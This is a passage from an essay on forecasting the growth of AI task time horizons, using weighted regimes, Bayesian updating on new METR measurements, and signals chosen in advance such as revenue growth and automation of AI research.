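| 4 months | 50% | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 2 months | 20% | 1,024 hours | 65,536 hours |
| Median of the mixture | | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Mean of the mixture | | about 285 hours | about 13,700 hours |

After one year, the median is the same as the forecast from the four-month trend, so reporting only the median hides the other two regimes. The mean is more than twice as high, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the regime with a 20% weight. Moving half of that weight to the four-month regime lowers the mean to about 195 hours and doesn't change the median. The weights are guesses too, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

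The table also supports shorter forecasts, because the highest outcome is about 20 times the lowest after one year and about 380 times after two. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Time horizons have grown at least exponentially since 2019, but the faster growth since 2024 has a much shorter record. It makes sense to extrapolate the latest slope over months and restart from each new measurement, as Hendry's robust rule does.

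New measurements should also change the weights. Under the three regimes, the horizon after six months would be about 29, 45 and 128 hours. Suppose METR then measures a horizon of 100 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the weights become about 1%, 30% and 68%, and the median forecast for the end of the year rises from 128 hours to 1,024.

Forecasters should choose such signals in advance, before there is a result they might want to explain away. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete, without help, software projects that last several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, while growth of twofold or less would point to later ones. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly passed the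 fourfold mark by May.

A signal is useful only if someone can measure it. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the 100-hour measurement in the example might never be made, or its error might be too large to distinguish the regimes. Kokotajlo would prefer a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months.

Forecasters also need to state what they are holding constant. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run therefore isn't evidence against those dates, but anyone using them to predict what will actually happen has to add an estimate of such delays.
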